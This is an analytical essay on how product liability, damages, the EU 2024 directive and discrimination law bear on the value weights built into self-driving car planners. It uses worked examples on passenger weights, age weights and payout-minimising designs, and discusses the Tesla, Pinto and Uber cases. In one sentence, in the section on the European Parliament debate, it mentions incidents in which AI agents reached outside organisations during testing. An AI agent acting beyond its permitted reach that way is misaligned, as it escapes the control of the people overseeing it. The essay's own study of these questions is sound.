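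The passenger-favouring setting fails on these numbers. Suppose changing the weight and retesting the cars would cost $2 million. This technically simple change would prevent 54 deaths at about $37,000 each. A pedestrian's family could present the changed weight as a reasonable alternative design and replay the crash to show that it would have kept the car away from the victim.

The manufacturer could answer that the alternative kills 36 of its own customers, and California's list of factors includes disadvantages to the consumer. But that is only one factor, and the same weighing would protect the company if it chose equal weights and a passenger's family sued. The judges in *Barker* relied on an earlier case about an exploding fuel tank, in which the court recognised that a different design might prevent the accident at issue but cause more injuries in other, more common accidents. A passenger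 weight of 3 might have saved the passenger whose family sued, but it would have killed 54 more people across the fleet.

A better defence would be to challenge the estimates. If swerving carried a 12% risk for the passenger, cars that relied on the 4% estimate would kill 108 passengers to save 90 pedestrians. A company that knew its harm model was unreliable for crashes into barriers might have good reason to keep the car in its lane. Courts differ on whether to judge such a decision by what engineers knew at the time of sale or by what is known at trial. According to Twerski and Henderson, most courts do not hold sellers responsible for information that was unavailable when they sold the product. In *Barker*, by contrast, the California court allowed a jury to find a design defective in hindsight.

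An equal-weight planner already chooses the path with the fewest expected deaths in every emergency, so a preference for the young cannot save more lives overall and can save fewer. If the 70-year-old faced a 12% risk and the child still faced 10%, the third setting would give the child's path a weighted risk of 0.15 and the 70-year-old's path 0.12. The car would head towards the 70-year-old, and over 100 such emergencies 12 people would die instead of 10.

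The preference looks much better when measured in life-years. In the original example, it saves 275 life-years because five children live instead of five older people. Neither *Barker* nor section 2(b) specifies whether a jury should count lives or years of life. The list of factors includes the gravity of the danger, and a company's lawyer could argue that losing 70 years is graver than losing 15. The risk-utility test alone therefore doesn't forbid an age weight.

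When both designs would cause the same number of deaths, the burden of proof may decide the case. Suppose an age-weighted car swerved away from a child and killed a 70-year-old who would have lived under equal weights. In a state that follows section 2(b), the 70-year-old's family would have to show that removing the age weight makes the car safer. In California, the company would have to prove that the benefits of its age weight outweigh the dangers. The equal death counts would not help either of them meet that burden. A child's family could use the California rule against an equal-weight car in the same way, but the company could point out that its design avoids the expense and errors of recognising people's ages.

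### Public approval as evidence

A manufacturer that used a learned preference might offer the survey behind it as evidence that the design was reasonable. Such evidence would help little under the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Barker*, because a product can meet everyone's expectations and still be defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The court cited its earlier decision that a jury could find a power lawn mower with an unguarded hole defective, even though buyers could see the hole and presumably understood the danger.

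Asking a million people how to weigh lives might be careful, and it could help the company against a negligence claim, where its conduct matters. In a strict liability case, however, the jury judges the product, and consulting the public does not change how many pedestrians the car kills. The court in *Barker* said that a manufacturer's reasonable precautions are no defense if the design turns out to be unsafe.

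The Moral Machine survey would be more relevant to the consumer-expectation test, but it asked visitors who should die, not how safe they expected a car to be. Their answers also depended on the options offered, and a company that relied on these forced choices to defend an age weight could expect opposing counsel to cite Bigman and Gray on that point.

In California, public opinion is more useful to a claimant than to a manufacturer. A design is defective if it fails either of the state's two tests. Evidence that people disapprove of a setting could help show that the car fell short of ordinary expectations. Evidence of approval could at most defeat that argument, and the manufacturer would still have to justify the risks.

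Public approval could count indirectly if it affected how many people used a safer product. A company might argue that nobody would buy a car that would endanger its passengers to protect others, and that people would keep driving themselves and kill more pedestrians. This would be a real disadvantage of the alternative design. The company would need evidence about what people buy, and answers to crash dilemmas do not provide it.

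### When the owner picks the setting

Gurney considers whether the owner, the manufacturer or the government should choose the car's priorities. In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor described an "ethical knob" that would let an owner or passenger choose, with settings ranging from putting other people first, through impartiality, to putting the passengers first.

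The knob would not take the manufacturer out of the lawsuit, because the company decides which positions to offer and that range is part of the design. California's test covers any reasonably foreseeable use, and a company that labels a position "passengers first" can foresee that someone will select it. A pedestrian's lawyer could propose the same knob without that position as the alternative design. In the invented fleet, if half the owners put passengers first and the other half chose equal weights, the cars would kill 73 people instead of 46.

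Owners could also become liable. Marchant and Lindor expect courts to find it harder to divide responsibility when a driver makes a negligent choice about an automated system, for example by switching it on in weather the manual warns against. An owner who selected a setting the manufacturer offered without a warning would have a much better excuse.

The knob protects the manufacturer most against claims by its own customers. A passenger who set it to put other people first and was then injured would face the defence of assumption of risk, meaning that the passenger knowingly accepted the danger. The defence would not work against an injured pedestrian, because she did not choose the setting.

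### The European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will apply to new cars in the European Union from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law, which will continue to apply to products that reached the market earlier. The original text covered products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December.

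The directive expressly treats software as a product. A company that sells a defective planner can therefore be liable alongside the carmaker that installs it. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers work outside any commercial activity. A university team that puts its planner's code online would usually be exempt, but a manufacturer that built the code into a car would still be liable for defects in the car.

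Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than EU or national law requires, or less safe than "a person is entitled to expect". The second test refers to a person rather than a consumer, so it readily covers pedestrians. It also concerns what people have a right to expect, which may differ from what they actually expect. A survey showing that most buyers expect their car to protect them first would therefore not settle how much protection they are entitled to when it puts pedestrians at greater risk.

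The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive lists circumstances for courts to consider, including the product's design, its foreseeable use and any recall. It does not require claimants to propose an alternative design, although they could still use one as evidence. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists or comes later. If a manufacturer's update changed the weight its system gives passengers from 3 to 1, the update alone would not prove that the earlier version was defective.

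The directive's reference to legal requirements could make some of this weighing unnecessary. Suppose a national law forbids age weights and a car with such a weight kills an older pedestrian. If the ban counts as a safety requirement, the car is defective and a court doesn't have to compare deaths with life-years. A manufacturer would reply that the ban protects equality and has nothing to do with the car's safety. The directive leaves that question to the courts.

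Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including updates, or from the lack of a necessary safety update. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control. If a car's planner learned from new ratings two years after the sale and began to pass cyclists too closely, the manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that the car was sold with a safe setting.

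The directive also largely settles who pays when the owner picks the setting. A manufacturer's liability to a pedestrian is not reduced because a third party, such as the owner, contributed to the damage, and no contract can exclude it. A court may reduce the damages if the injured person was at fault, which could affect an owner injured by a setting they chose. A business that rewrites the weights without the manufacturer's consent and then sells the cars can itself become liable as a manufacturer if the change is substantial. Choosing a setting that came with the car would be very unlikely to count as a substantial change, because the original manufacturer must have foreseen it.

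### Proving what the software weighed

Outsiders rarely know what weights a car uses. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, but it can protect trade secrets and require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law-firm briefing, advises that a company may have to compile an explanation instead of just handing over existing documents. If the car learned a preference from data, a file of millions of model parameters might not be enough.

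The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court will presume a defect if any of these conditions applies:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

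Suppose a car swerves away from a child and kills a 70-year-old, and the victim's family suspects that the car's software weighs people's ages. Video of the swerve might make the claim plausible enough to obtain disclosure from the company. If the company hands over a neural network that nobody can interpret, the family could argue that proof is excessively difficult and use other recorded swerves to show that an age preference is likely. The company could rebut the presumption by replaying the crash with the two pedestrians' ages swapped and showing that the car takes the same path.

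Some countries may make the claimant's task even easier. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". The directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own, so courts may have to decide whether this wording is lawful.

### Compliance with the law as a defence

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect is "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". This defence applies only if the law required the dangerous feature. Suppose a statute bans age weights, and a car that gives all ages equal weight kills a child whom an age weight would have saved. If a court found the car defective because it lacked an age weight, the manufacturer could use this defence. A carmaker in a country that merely permitted a passenger weight of 3 could not use it. Nor could a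 carmaker that copied its weight from a national survey, because public approval is not a legal requirement.

The directive contains another defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It is of little use to a company that wrote the weight itself. A company whose model had picked up a preference unnoticed might try it, but the defence depends on what science could have revealed, not on what the company knew. Researchers already measure age preferences in language models, so a manufacturer would struggle to show that nobody could have found the problem. The directive lets countries withdraw this defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

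### National laws and the dispute in Parliament

The 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several will miss the deadline or barely meet it. In August, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Slovakia has since finished too, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which the law firm Wolf Theiss maintains for central and south-eastern Europe. In late November, the tracker still listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as working on drafts or bills.

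Germany, whose road law already restricts value settings, has a new product liability law that takes effect on 9 December. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), a notice on the parliament's website, gave 8 October as the date of the Bundestag's vote. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the law that month, in the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989.

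If a country is late in adopting the directive, victims there cannot rely on it to sue a company, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Until Poland passes its law, for example, a pedestrian there would have to sue under the existing civil code, although judges must interpret the code in line with the directive as far as they can. Bulgaria's draft law would cover products sold after 8 December even if parliament adopts it later.

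In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion to the directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who bring fault-based claims over harm from AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the decision came back before the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, demanded a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

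The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*) that the centre-right member Axel Voss was among those pointing to gaps in the law. Recent incidents in which AI agents reached outside organisations during testing had made the debate urgent.

For self-driving cars, the new product liability directive already covers most of what supporters of a new act want. The main exception is testing. A company can escape liability under the directive by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. It might use this defence if a prototype injured someone, and the victim would then need another claim, such as negligence.

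The gap is wider for software that ranks people without physically injuring them. The product liability directive compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. If a hiring program rejects a job applicant because of age, the applicant has normally suffered none of these. The Commission had cited discrimination by recruitment software as an example of what its withdrawn proposal would help people challenge. The AI Act imposes duties and fines on companies but gives the applicant no claim for compensation, so the applicant has to rely on discrimination law.

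## How damages and juries change the manufacturer's calculation

A manufacturer that expects some of its cars to injure people can estimate what each injury will cost it. The amount depends on who is hurt, which state's law applies and what the jury thinks of the company. If the manufacturer programs its cars to keep that amount low, the rules on damages help determine the value choices built into the cars.

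### Programming for predicted liability

In October 2016, the Mercedes-Benz executive Christoph von Hugo implied in a magazine interview that the company's self-driving cars would save the people inside even if pedestrians died. After an outcry, Mercedes said the magazine had misquoted him. *Amoral Machines* (Casey, 2017) uses the episode to argue that the debate about ethical machines has overlooked the law. Casey argues that a profit-maximising company will design its cars to minimise its legal liability, whatever anyone thinks is right. He takes the idea from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, whose "bad man", described in 1897, has no interest in ethics but still wants to avoid paying damages or going to jail.

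In Casey's main example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road and a self-driving car cannot stop in time. It can hit them or swerve and overturn, injuring its one passenger. If the manufacturer must pay for all the harm its cars cause, five claims cost more than one, so the car swerves. Under contributory negligence, which denies compensation to anyone whose own carelessness contributed to the accident, the teenagers receive nothing. Only the passenger's claim would then cost the manufacturer money, so the car hits the teenagers.

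The problem persists under comparative negligence, which most US states now use and which reduces an award by the injured person's share of the fault. Suppose each teenager is 60% to blame and each injury would otherwise cost the same. In California, the company would pay 40% of five claims, or the equivalent of two full claims, so injuring the passenger is cheaper because it leads to only one. In Texas, people who are more than 50% at fault recover nothing, so hitting the teenagers is cheaper. A company that followed Casey's logic would ship different software to the two states.

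Casey compares this calculation with Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Hand's formula includes harm to anyone, while a company that minimises liability counts only the harm it expects to pay for.

Casey's evidence that companies behave this way is thin. He points out that Tesla tied the speed of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to the posted limit instead of asking philosophers for the most ethical speed. But Tesla was following a clear rule, which an ethical company would probably do too, so the example doesn't show that companies calculate payouts where the rule is unclear. Casey also assumes for simplicity that the manufacturer always pays under strict liability, but under current law a claimant normally has to prove a defect.

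In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) argues that making manufacturers compensate crash victims may not lead to safer designs. In his model, two self-driving cars collide and each owner suffers a $25,000 loss. Without liability, each owner bears that loss. If each manufacturer must pay for the harm to the other owner, it recovers the money by charging its own customer a fee for every mile travelled. Each owner is then compensated for the crash but has paid $25,000 in fees. Either way, an owner bears only half of the $50,000 total, so buyers demand no more safety than they would without liability. Shavell proposes that manufacturers pay damages to the state instead.

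Shavell's model leaves out pedestrians. It also treats safety as a single quantity, so its cars cannot be designed to protect one person over another. If they could, liability would affect whom they protected, even if the total risk stayed the same. Without liability, buyers would pay only for their own protection. When manufacturers must compensate other people, harm to those people raises the mileage fee, so the cheapest car to run is one that protects them. Buyers would still resist such a car, because no payment makes up for their own death.

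### What each death would cost

After a fatal crash, the victim's family can usually claim the financial support they have lost. Most states also let them claim for the loss of the person's company. Because lost support depends on the victim's earnings, some deaths cost a manufacturer much more than others.

Suppose a car must head towards one of two pedestrians. One is a 45-year-old surgeon who earns $300,000 a year, would have worked for another 20 years and spends 70% of her income on her family. The other is a 75-year-old retired teacher. The figures below are invented and ignore interest and inflation.

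| | Surgeon | Retired teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Lost financial support | $4.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Lost companionship | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Total if the person dies | $6.2 million | $2.1 million |
| Expected payout at a 10% risk of death | $620,000 | $210,000 |

A car that minimises expected payouts steers toward the teacher. It would do so even if her risk of death were 25% and the surgeon's only 10%, because the expected payout for her would still be lower, at $525,000. Over 100 such emergencies, this choice would save the company $9.5 million and cause 15 more deaths. Because of the damages rules, the car counts the surgeon's death almost three times as heavily as the teacher's, although nobody wrote a weight for age or income into the software.

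An autonomous car can estimate a stranger's age from a camera image and determine its own location, though it cannot detect the stranger's salary. A model trained on past settlements might learn that injuries near retirement homes or in poor districts lead to smaller settlements, and give less weight to the risk to everyone who walks there.

The size of the distortion depends on the other parts of the award. New York has traditionally limited wrongful-death damages mainly to financial losses. If the families in the example could claim nothing for companionship, the surgeon's death would cost 42 times as much as the teacher's. Large awards for grief narrow the gap. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, jurors assessed the pain and suffering of the dead woman's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). If each family in the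 example received $59 million for companionship, the surgeon's death would cost only 7% more than the teacher's.

In the same verdict, the jury assessed the losses of the woman's boyfriend, who survived with serious injuries, at $70 million. Survivors may need decades of medical care, which creates another distortion, because a car designed to minimise payouts could sometimes select a collision likely to kill someone over one likely to disable them. A harm model that treats death as the worst outcome would lead to the opposite choice.

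### Traits that cannot reduce an award

Expert witnesses in US courts have long estimated lost earnings from tables that separate people by race and sex. The tables matter most for children, who have no earnings record. If a table predicts lower pay for women, killing a girl costs the manufacturer less than killing a boy, so a manufacturer that designs its cars to minimise payouts has a financial reason to protect girls less.

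Some courts and legislatures have restricted the practice. *G.M.M. v. Kimpson*, a 2015 case in a federal court in Brooklyn, concerned a child poisoned by lead paint. The defence wanted to use statistics about Hispanic people's education to argue that he would have earned relatively little anyway. Judge Jack Weinstein refused to allow this on constitutional grounds and required an estimate based on the child and his family, including his parents' university degrees. The decision does not bind other courts because it came from a trial court.

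California went further with a statute that took effect in 2020. In injury and wrongful death claims, it bars reducing damages for lost earnings or earning capacity because of race, ethnicity or gender. A carmaker can therefore no longer expect to pay less in California because a victim was a girl or belonged to an ethnic minority with low average pay.

Neither *Kimpson* nor the California statute covers age. Lost future earnings depend on how many working years a person had left, so they would be hard to calculate without considering age. Laws against age discrimination apply only to particular activities and do not generally stop a court from making that calculation. Courts can also still use an adult victim's actual salary. If women in a district earn less than men, the women's families may receive less even when no one uses a table based on sex.

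A company could therefore predict damages lawfully and still produce a car that protects older and poorer people less. If its designers wrote the same preference into the software as an age weight, that would be direct discrimination wherever discrimination law applied. Casey argues that voters should change the liability rules until the cheapest design is also the most ethical one. For age, this would mean that the amount the manufacturer pays no longer depends on the victim's earnings. For example, the manufacturer could pay a fixed penalty for each death, while the family could still receive compensation based on what it had lost.

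### The Pinto memo and what jurors really saw

A company that writes down such a calculation may have to show it to a jury. The usual cautionary example is the Ford Pinto, a small car from the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind. In the popular version of the story, Ford calculated in a memo that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than an $11 repair, and a jury that saw the memo punished the company.

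The memo existed, but it was about something else. Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged ‘Ford’*, a legal blog's archive page, summarises research by the law professor Gary Schwartz, who showed in 1991 that the memo covered American cars in general. Ford had prepared it in 1973 for NHTSA, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks when cars roll over. It compared the following amounts:

- **Cost:** $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or about $137 million.
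- **Benefit:** 180 deaths avoided at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, or about $49.5 million.

The $200,000 in the Ford memo came from the regulator's estimate of what a death costs society. The memo did not predict what Ford would pay in lawsuits, so it is a poor example of a company minimising its liability.

The famous trial, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, followed a 1972 crash in California that killed a Pinto's driver and severely burned her 13-year-old passenger. In 1978, the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The judge reduced them to $3.5 million. Jurors had heard that Ford's own crash tests revealed the danger and that the company put off inexpensive improvements to save money. This evidence of a cost trade-off hurt Ford, as the popular story says, but it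 did not come from the memo, which the judge had kept out of the trial. An appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981 because it considered trading lives for profits in this way reprehensible.

After three teenagers died in a Pinto in Indiana, prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, but another jury acquitted the company in 1980. Epstein, a law professor who wrote about the case at the time, describes how Ford had the trial moved some fifty miles to escape local hostility.

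A General Motors memo comes closer to the document that people imagine Ford wrote. In 1973, a GM engineer multiplied 500 deaths a year from fuel fires by $200,000 and divided the total by 41 million cars to get about $2.40 per car. Lawyers used his memo against the company in a Los Angeles case over a Chevrolet Malibu fire, and in 1999 the jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The judge later cut this to about $1.1 billion.

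In a 2017 article, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith compared the Pinto case to the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. He treats both as problems of cost-benefit analysis, which designers of automated driving systems cannot easily avoid. A driver who swerves in a panic leaves no record of how she weighed the people in front of her, but an automated system's cost function, which engineers write months before the crash, is such a record.

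### How jurors and judges react

In 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi published an experiment in which almost 500 people eligible for jury service considered a carmaker that had rejected a safety improvement because of its cost. Participants who read that the company had first carried out a cost-benefit analysis tended to award more in punitive damages than those who read about a company that had not. Awards were higher still against companies that placed a higher value on each life, even though a higher value would lead a company to make more of its cars safer. One explanation is that participants started from the company's figure and chose a penalty large enough to exceed it.

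Marchant and Bazzi's *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* lists cost-benefit analysis among the factors likely to turn jurors against makers of self-driving cars. It also describes betrayal aversion, the tendency to react more strongly when a product that promises safety causes harm. In one study it cites, people would accept double the risk of dying in a crash or fire to avoid a small chance that a safety device would kill them. The death of a passenger whose car gave everyone's safety equal weight and swerved to protect a pedestrian fits this pattern closely, especially if the company advertised the car as safer than a human driver.

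Such findings give companies a reason to avoid writing their trade-offs down. This is easier when a system learns its preferences, because no document has to state how much weight it gives each side of a trade-off. But Marchant and Bazzi suggest that hiding a known danger may be the greatest risk factor for punitive damages, and they list failure to gather safety information as another common cause. A company that never tested what its model had learned would risk punitive damages for that failure. Claimants may also be able to prove fault without finding the weights. Casey (2020) argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that they can use circumstantial evidence instead of identifying a faulty line of code.

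Judges also appear to treat self-driving cars more harshly than human drivers. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave short written cases to 967 judges, most of them trial judges, at conferences in the United States and Canada. In every case, a taxi hit a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building fooled either the human driver or the car's sensors. They told the judges that self-driving and human-driven taxis had similar accident rates.

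In the study of fault, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. Judges assigned the taxi 52% of the fault on average when it was self-driving and 43% when a human drove it. In the states involved, a person who is mostly to blame recovers nothing, so this difference often decided whether she received anything. The share of judges who assigned the taxi at least half of the fault was 67% when it was self-driving and 51% when a human drove it. On these figures, a company that gave jaywalkers less weight because it expected to owe them nothing would be wrong in about two out of three cases.

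In the study of damages, the pedestrian was in a crosswalk, the company had accepted liability and the judges only had to set an amount for pain and suffering. For the same injury, the average award was $330,000 when the taxi was self-driving and $256,000 when a human drove it. The median was $100,000 in both groups, so the gap between the averages came from the highest and lowest awards. For example, 6% of judges awarded nothing against the self-driving taxi, compared with 13% against the human driver. The average still matters to a company that expects to pay many awards, because it determines the total it pays. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure, which makes this study less reliable than the study of fault.

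The taxis in these experiments failed to see someone and did not choose between victims. Rachlinski and Wistrich also review research in which members of the public judged a swerve that killed one person to save five. In one experiment, people considered the swerve morally appropriate whether a human or a machine made it. In another, they were more willing to approve of it when a human made it. Related research found that people held the machine more responsible than a human for the choice. A company could therefore program the choice that most people prefer and still be blamed more than a driver would be.

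### Benavides and the Tesla settlements

The Florida case produced the largest verdict so far in this area. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and struck a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

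In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company alone. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial. In February 2026, the trial judge declined to set the verdict aside, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

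The claimants argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had not properly warned drivers about its limits. Nobody claimed that the car had weighed one person's life against another's. The jury heard that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not built for, and heard arguments about whether its name encouraged them to stop paying attention. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) calls the result a major vindication of the claimants' theory of defect and a warning about Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver.

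Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and objects to any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court accepted that argument broadly, a pedestrian would find it harder to challenge a passenger-favouring weight that every manufacturer used.

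The attorneys general of the same three states want the court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported. The limit would reduce those damages from $200 million to about $128 million. A Florida bill to restrict the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March, but Electrek notes that its sponsor can file it again.

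Punitive damages on this scale could reverse the calculation in the example of the surgeon and the teacher. The payout-minimising setting saved the company $9.5 million over 100 emergencies. A 5% chance of a single $200 million award would cost more than that on average. Even if punitive damages were limited to three times compensation, the family of a retired teacher could win up to $6.3 million in them, and two such awards would exceed the saving. A company that followed Casey's advice and included jury anger in its forecast might therefore decide against the setting, provided it expected jurors to find out about it.

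Cases often settle before a jury can decide them. In 2023 Tesla won two California trials over Autopilot crashes, but after the Florida verdict it settled several cases before trial. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025) describes one over a teenager's death in a 2019 crash. In 2026 the company settled with the daughter of Johna Story, a 71-year-old killed in Arizona in 2023 by a Model Y running Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that the crash led NHTSA to investigate whether the car's cameras can detect hazards in glare, dust or fog.

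In September 2026, Tesla settled another lawsuit, over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck parked across a California motorway. The crash killed the driver, Genesis Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injured his brother. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* points out that a trial would have put Elon Musk's claims about Autopilot in front of jurors. Like the Florida case, these lawsuits were about what the system failed to detect, how Tesla marketed it and how far drivers relied on it.

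No court appears to have ruled on a value setting as such. The closest case may be that of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test car killed her in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. Marchant and Bazzi report that the car's sensors had detected her about six seconds earlier, which left enough time to stop. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, to prevent erratic manoeuvres, and relied on a human operator instead. The operator was watching a television show on her phone. Uber had accepted more risk to people on the road for a smoother drive. It settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks, before a court could examine that choice.

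## Which discrimination laws apply to an autonomous system

A discrimination statute can prohibit a value setting before it has hurt anyone, but only if the statute covers the company, the trait and the activity. In most of the United States and Europe, no general discrimination law clearly forbids a private company's car from ranking pedestrians by age. Writers on self-driving cars often assume that one does. For example, Wilk (2019), in *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy*, describes a car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother, and asks what should happen "if the law forbids age discrimination".

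### Coverage, statute by statute

The last column of the table concerns a pedestrian whom a private company's car has struck because of a value setting.

| Law | Who must obey it | Traits | Activities | Does it protect the pedestrian? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution, equal protection clause | State and local government | Any, with strict review for race and weak review for age | All government action | No |
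| Civil Rights Act 1964, Title II | Hotels, restaurants, filling stations, places of entertainment | Race, colour, religion, national origin | Serving the public | No |
| Section 1981 (US, 1866) | Public bodies and private parties | Race, including ancestry | Contracts; equal benefit of laws that protect people and property | Possibly for race, never for age |
| Age Discrimination Act 1975 (US) | Recipients of federal money | Age | The funded programme | Only if federal funding covers the fleet |
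| Age Discrimination in Employment Act 1967 (US) | Employers with 20 or more staff, employment agencies, unions | Age, from 40 upwards | Employment | No |
| Americans with Disabilities Act 1990, Title III | Businesses open to the public, private transport companies | Disability | Access to goods, services and transport | Probably not |
| Unruh Civil Rights Act (California) | Businesses | Race, sex, disability and others; courts have added age | Serving customers | Probably not |
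| EU Charter, Article 21 | EU institutions, and member states applying EU law | Any, including age | Matters within EU law | Not by itself |
| EU race directive (2000/43) | Public and private bodies, through national law | Race, ethnic origin | Work, education, goods and services | Unclear for race, no for age |
| EU sex directive (2004/113) | Providers of goods and services, through national law | Sex | Goods and services | Unclear for sex, no for age |
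| EU proposal of 2008 | Public and private bodies | Age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation | Goods, services, housing, education | No, because it is not law |
| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Employers, service providers, public bodies | Nine traits, including age | Work, services, public functions and others | Arguable, but the company can try to justify an age weight |

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws", so it does not bind private carmakers. A city that ran its own robotaxis would have to obey it, but courts would ask only whether weighting people by age was a rational way to pursue a legitimate purpose. The Supreme Court applied this test in 1976 to a Massachusetts law that made state police officers retire at 50. It upheld the law, even though Robert Murgia, the officer who sued, had passed a physical examination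 four months before the state retired him.

Section 1981 comes closest to helping a pedestrian, though only against racial discrimination. Besides the right to make contracts, it gives everyone the "full and equal benefit of all laws" for the security of persons and property that white citizens enjoy. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a private company can violate that clause. A claimant must also prove that the company discriminated intentionally and would have acted differently but for the pedestrian's race.

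The two federal age discrimination statutes are narrow. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers and applicants aged 40 or over. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 protects people of every age, but only in programmes that receive federal money, and it has exceptions where age is necessary to a programme's normal operation. The 1975 act matters more to hospitals, many of which receive federal money, than to robotaxi companies.

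California's Unruh Act entitles people to "full and equal accommodations, advantages, facilities, privileges, or services" in business establishments. Its list of protected traits omits age, but the state's courts treat the list as a set of examples. In 2018 a California appeal court allowed an age discrimination claim against the dating service Tinder, which charged $19.99 a month for its premium version to users aged 30 and over and no more than $14.99 to younger users. A robotaxi company that gave its older passengers less protection could face a similar claim. However, the Unruh Act protects people who seek a business's services, and a pedestrian has not sought the robotaxi company's. The Americans with Disabilities Act has the same limit, because it prohibits private transport companies from discriminating against disabled people in their enjoyment of the service.

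In the European Union, Article 21 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on any ground, including age. It binds member states only when they implement EU law, and it does not extend EU law to new subjects. EU legislation on age discrimination covers employment. In 2008 the Commission proposed extending it to goods and services, but the proposal needs the agreement of every member state and has never had it. Some countries have gone further. Germany's general equal-treatment act, for example, covers age in mass consumer contracts, but a pedestrian has no contract with the car's operator.

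The British act applies most broadly. It bars service providers from discriminating against a person in providing a service, including by subjecting that person to "any other detriment". A pedestrian could argue that being run over is a detriment, but this rule is mainly about people who want the service, and a court might confine it to them. Even if she won that argument, section 13 would let the company defend direct age discrimination as "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", a defence it does not offer for race or sex. The act's rules on services do not protect anyone under 18 from age discrimination, so a child could not use them to challenge a car that favoured adults.

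### A robotaxi that discounts people over 70

Suppose a private robotaxi company programs its cars to multiply a pedestrian's risk of death by 0.8 if the pedestrian is over 70 and by 1 otherwise. In an emergency, a car must head towards either a 75-year-old, who would face a 6% risk of death, or a 40-year-old, who would face a 5% risk. The weighted risks are 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and 1 × 5 = 5, so the car heads towards the older person. Over 1,000 such emergencies, about 60 people would die, compared with about 50 under equal weights.

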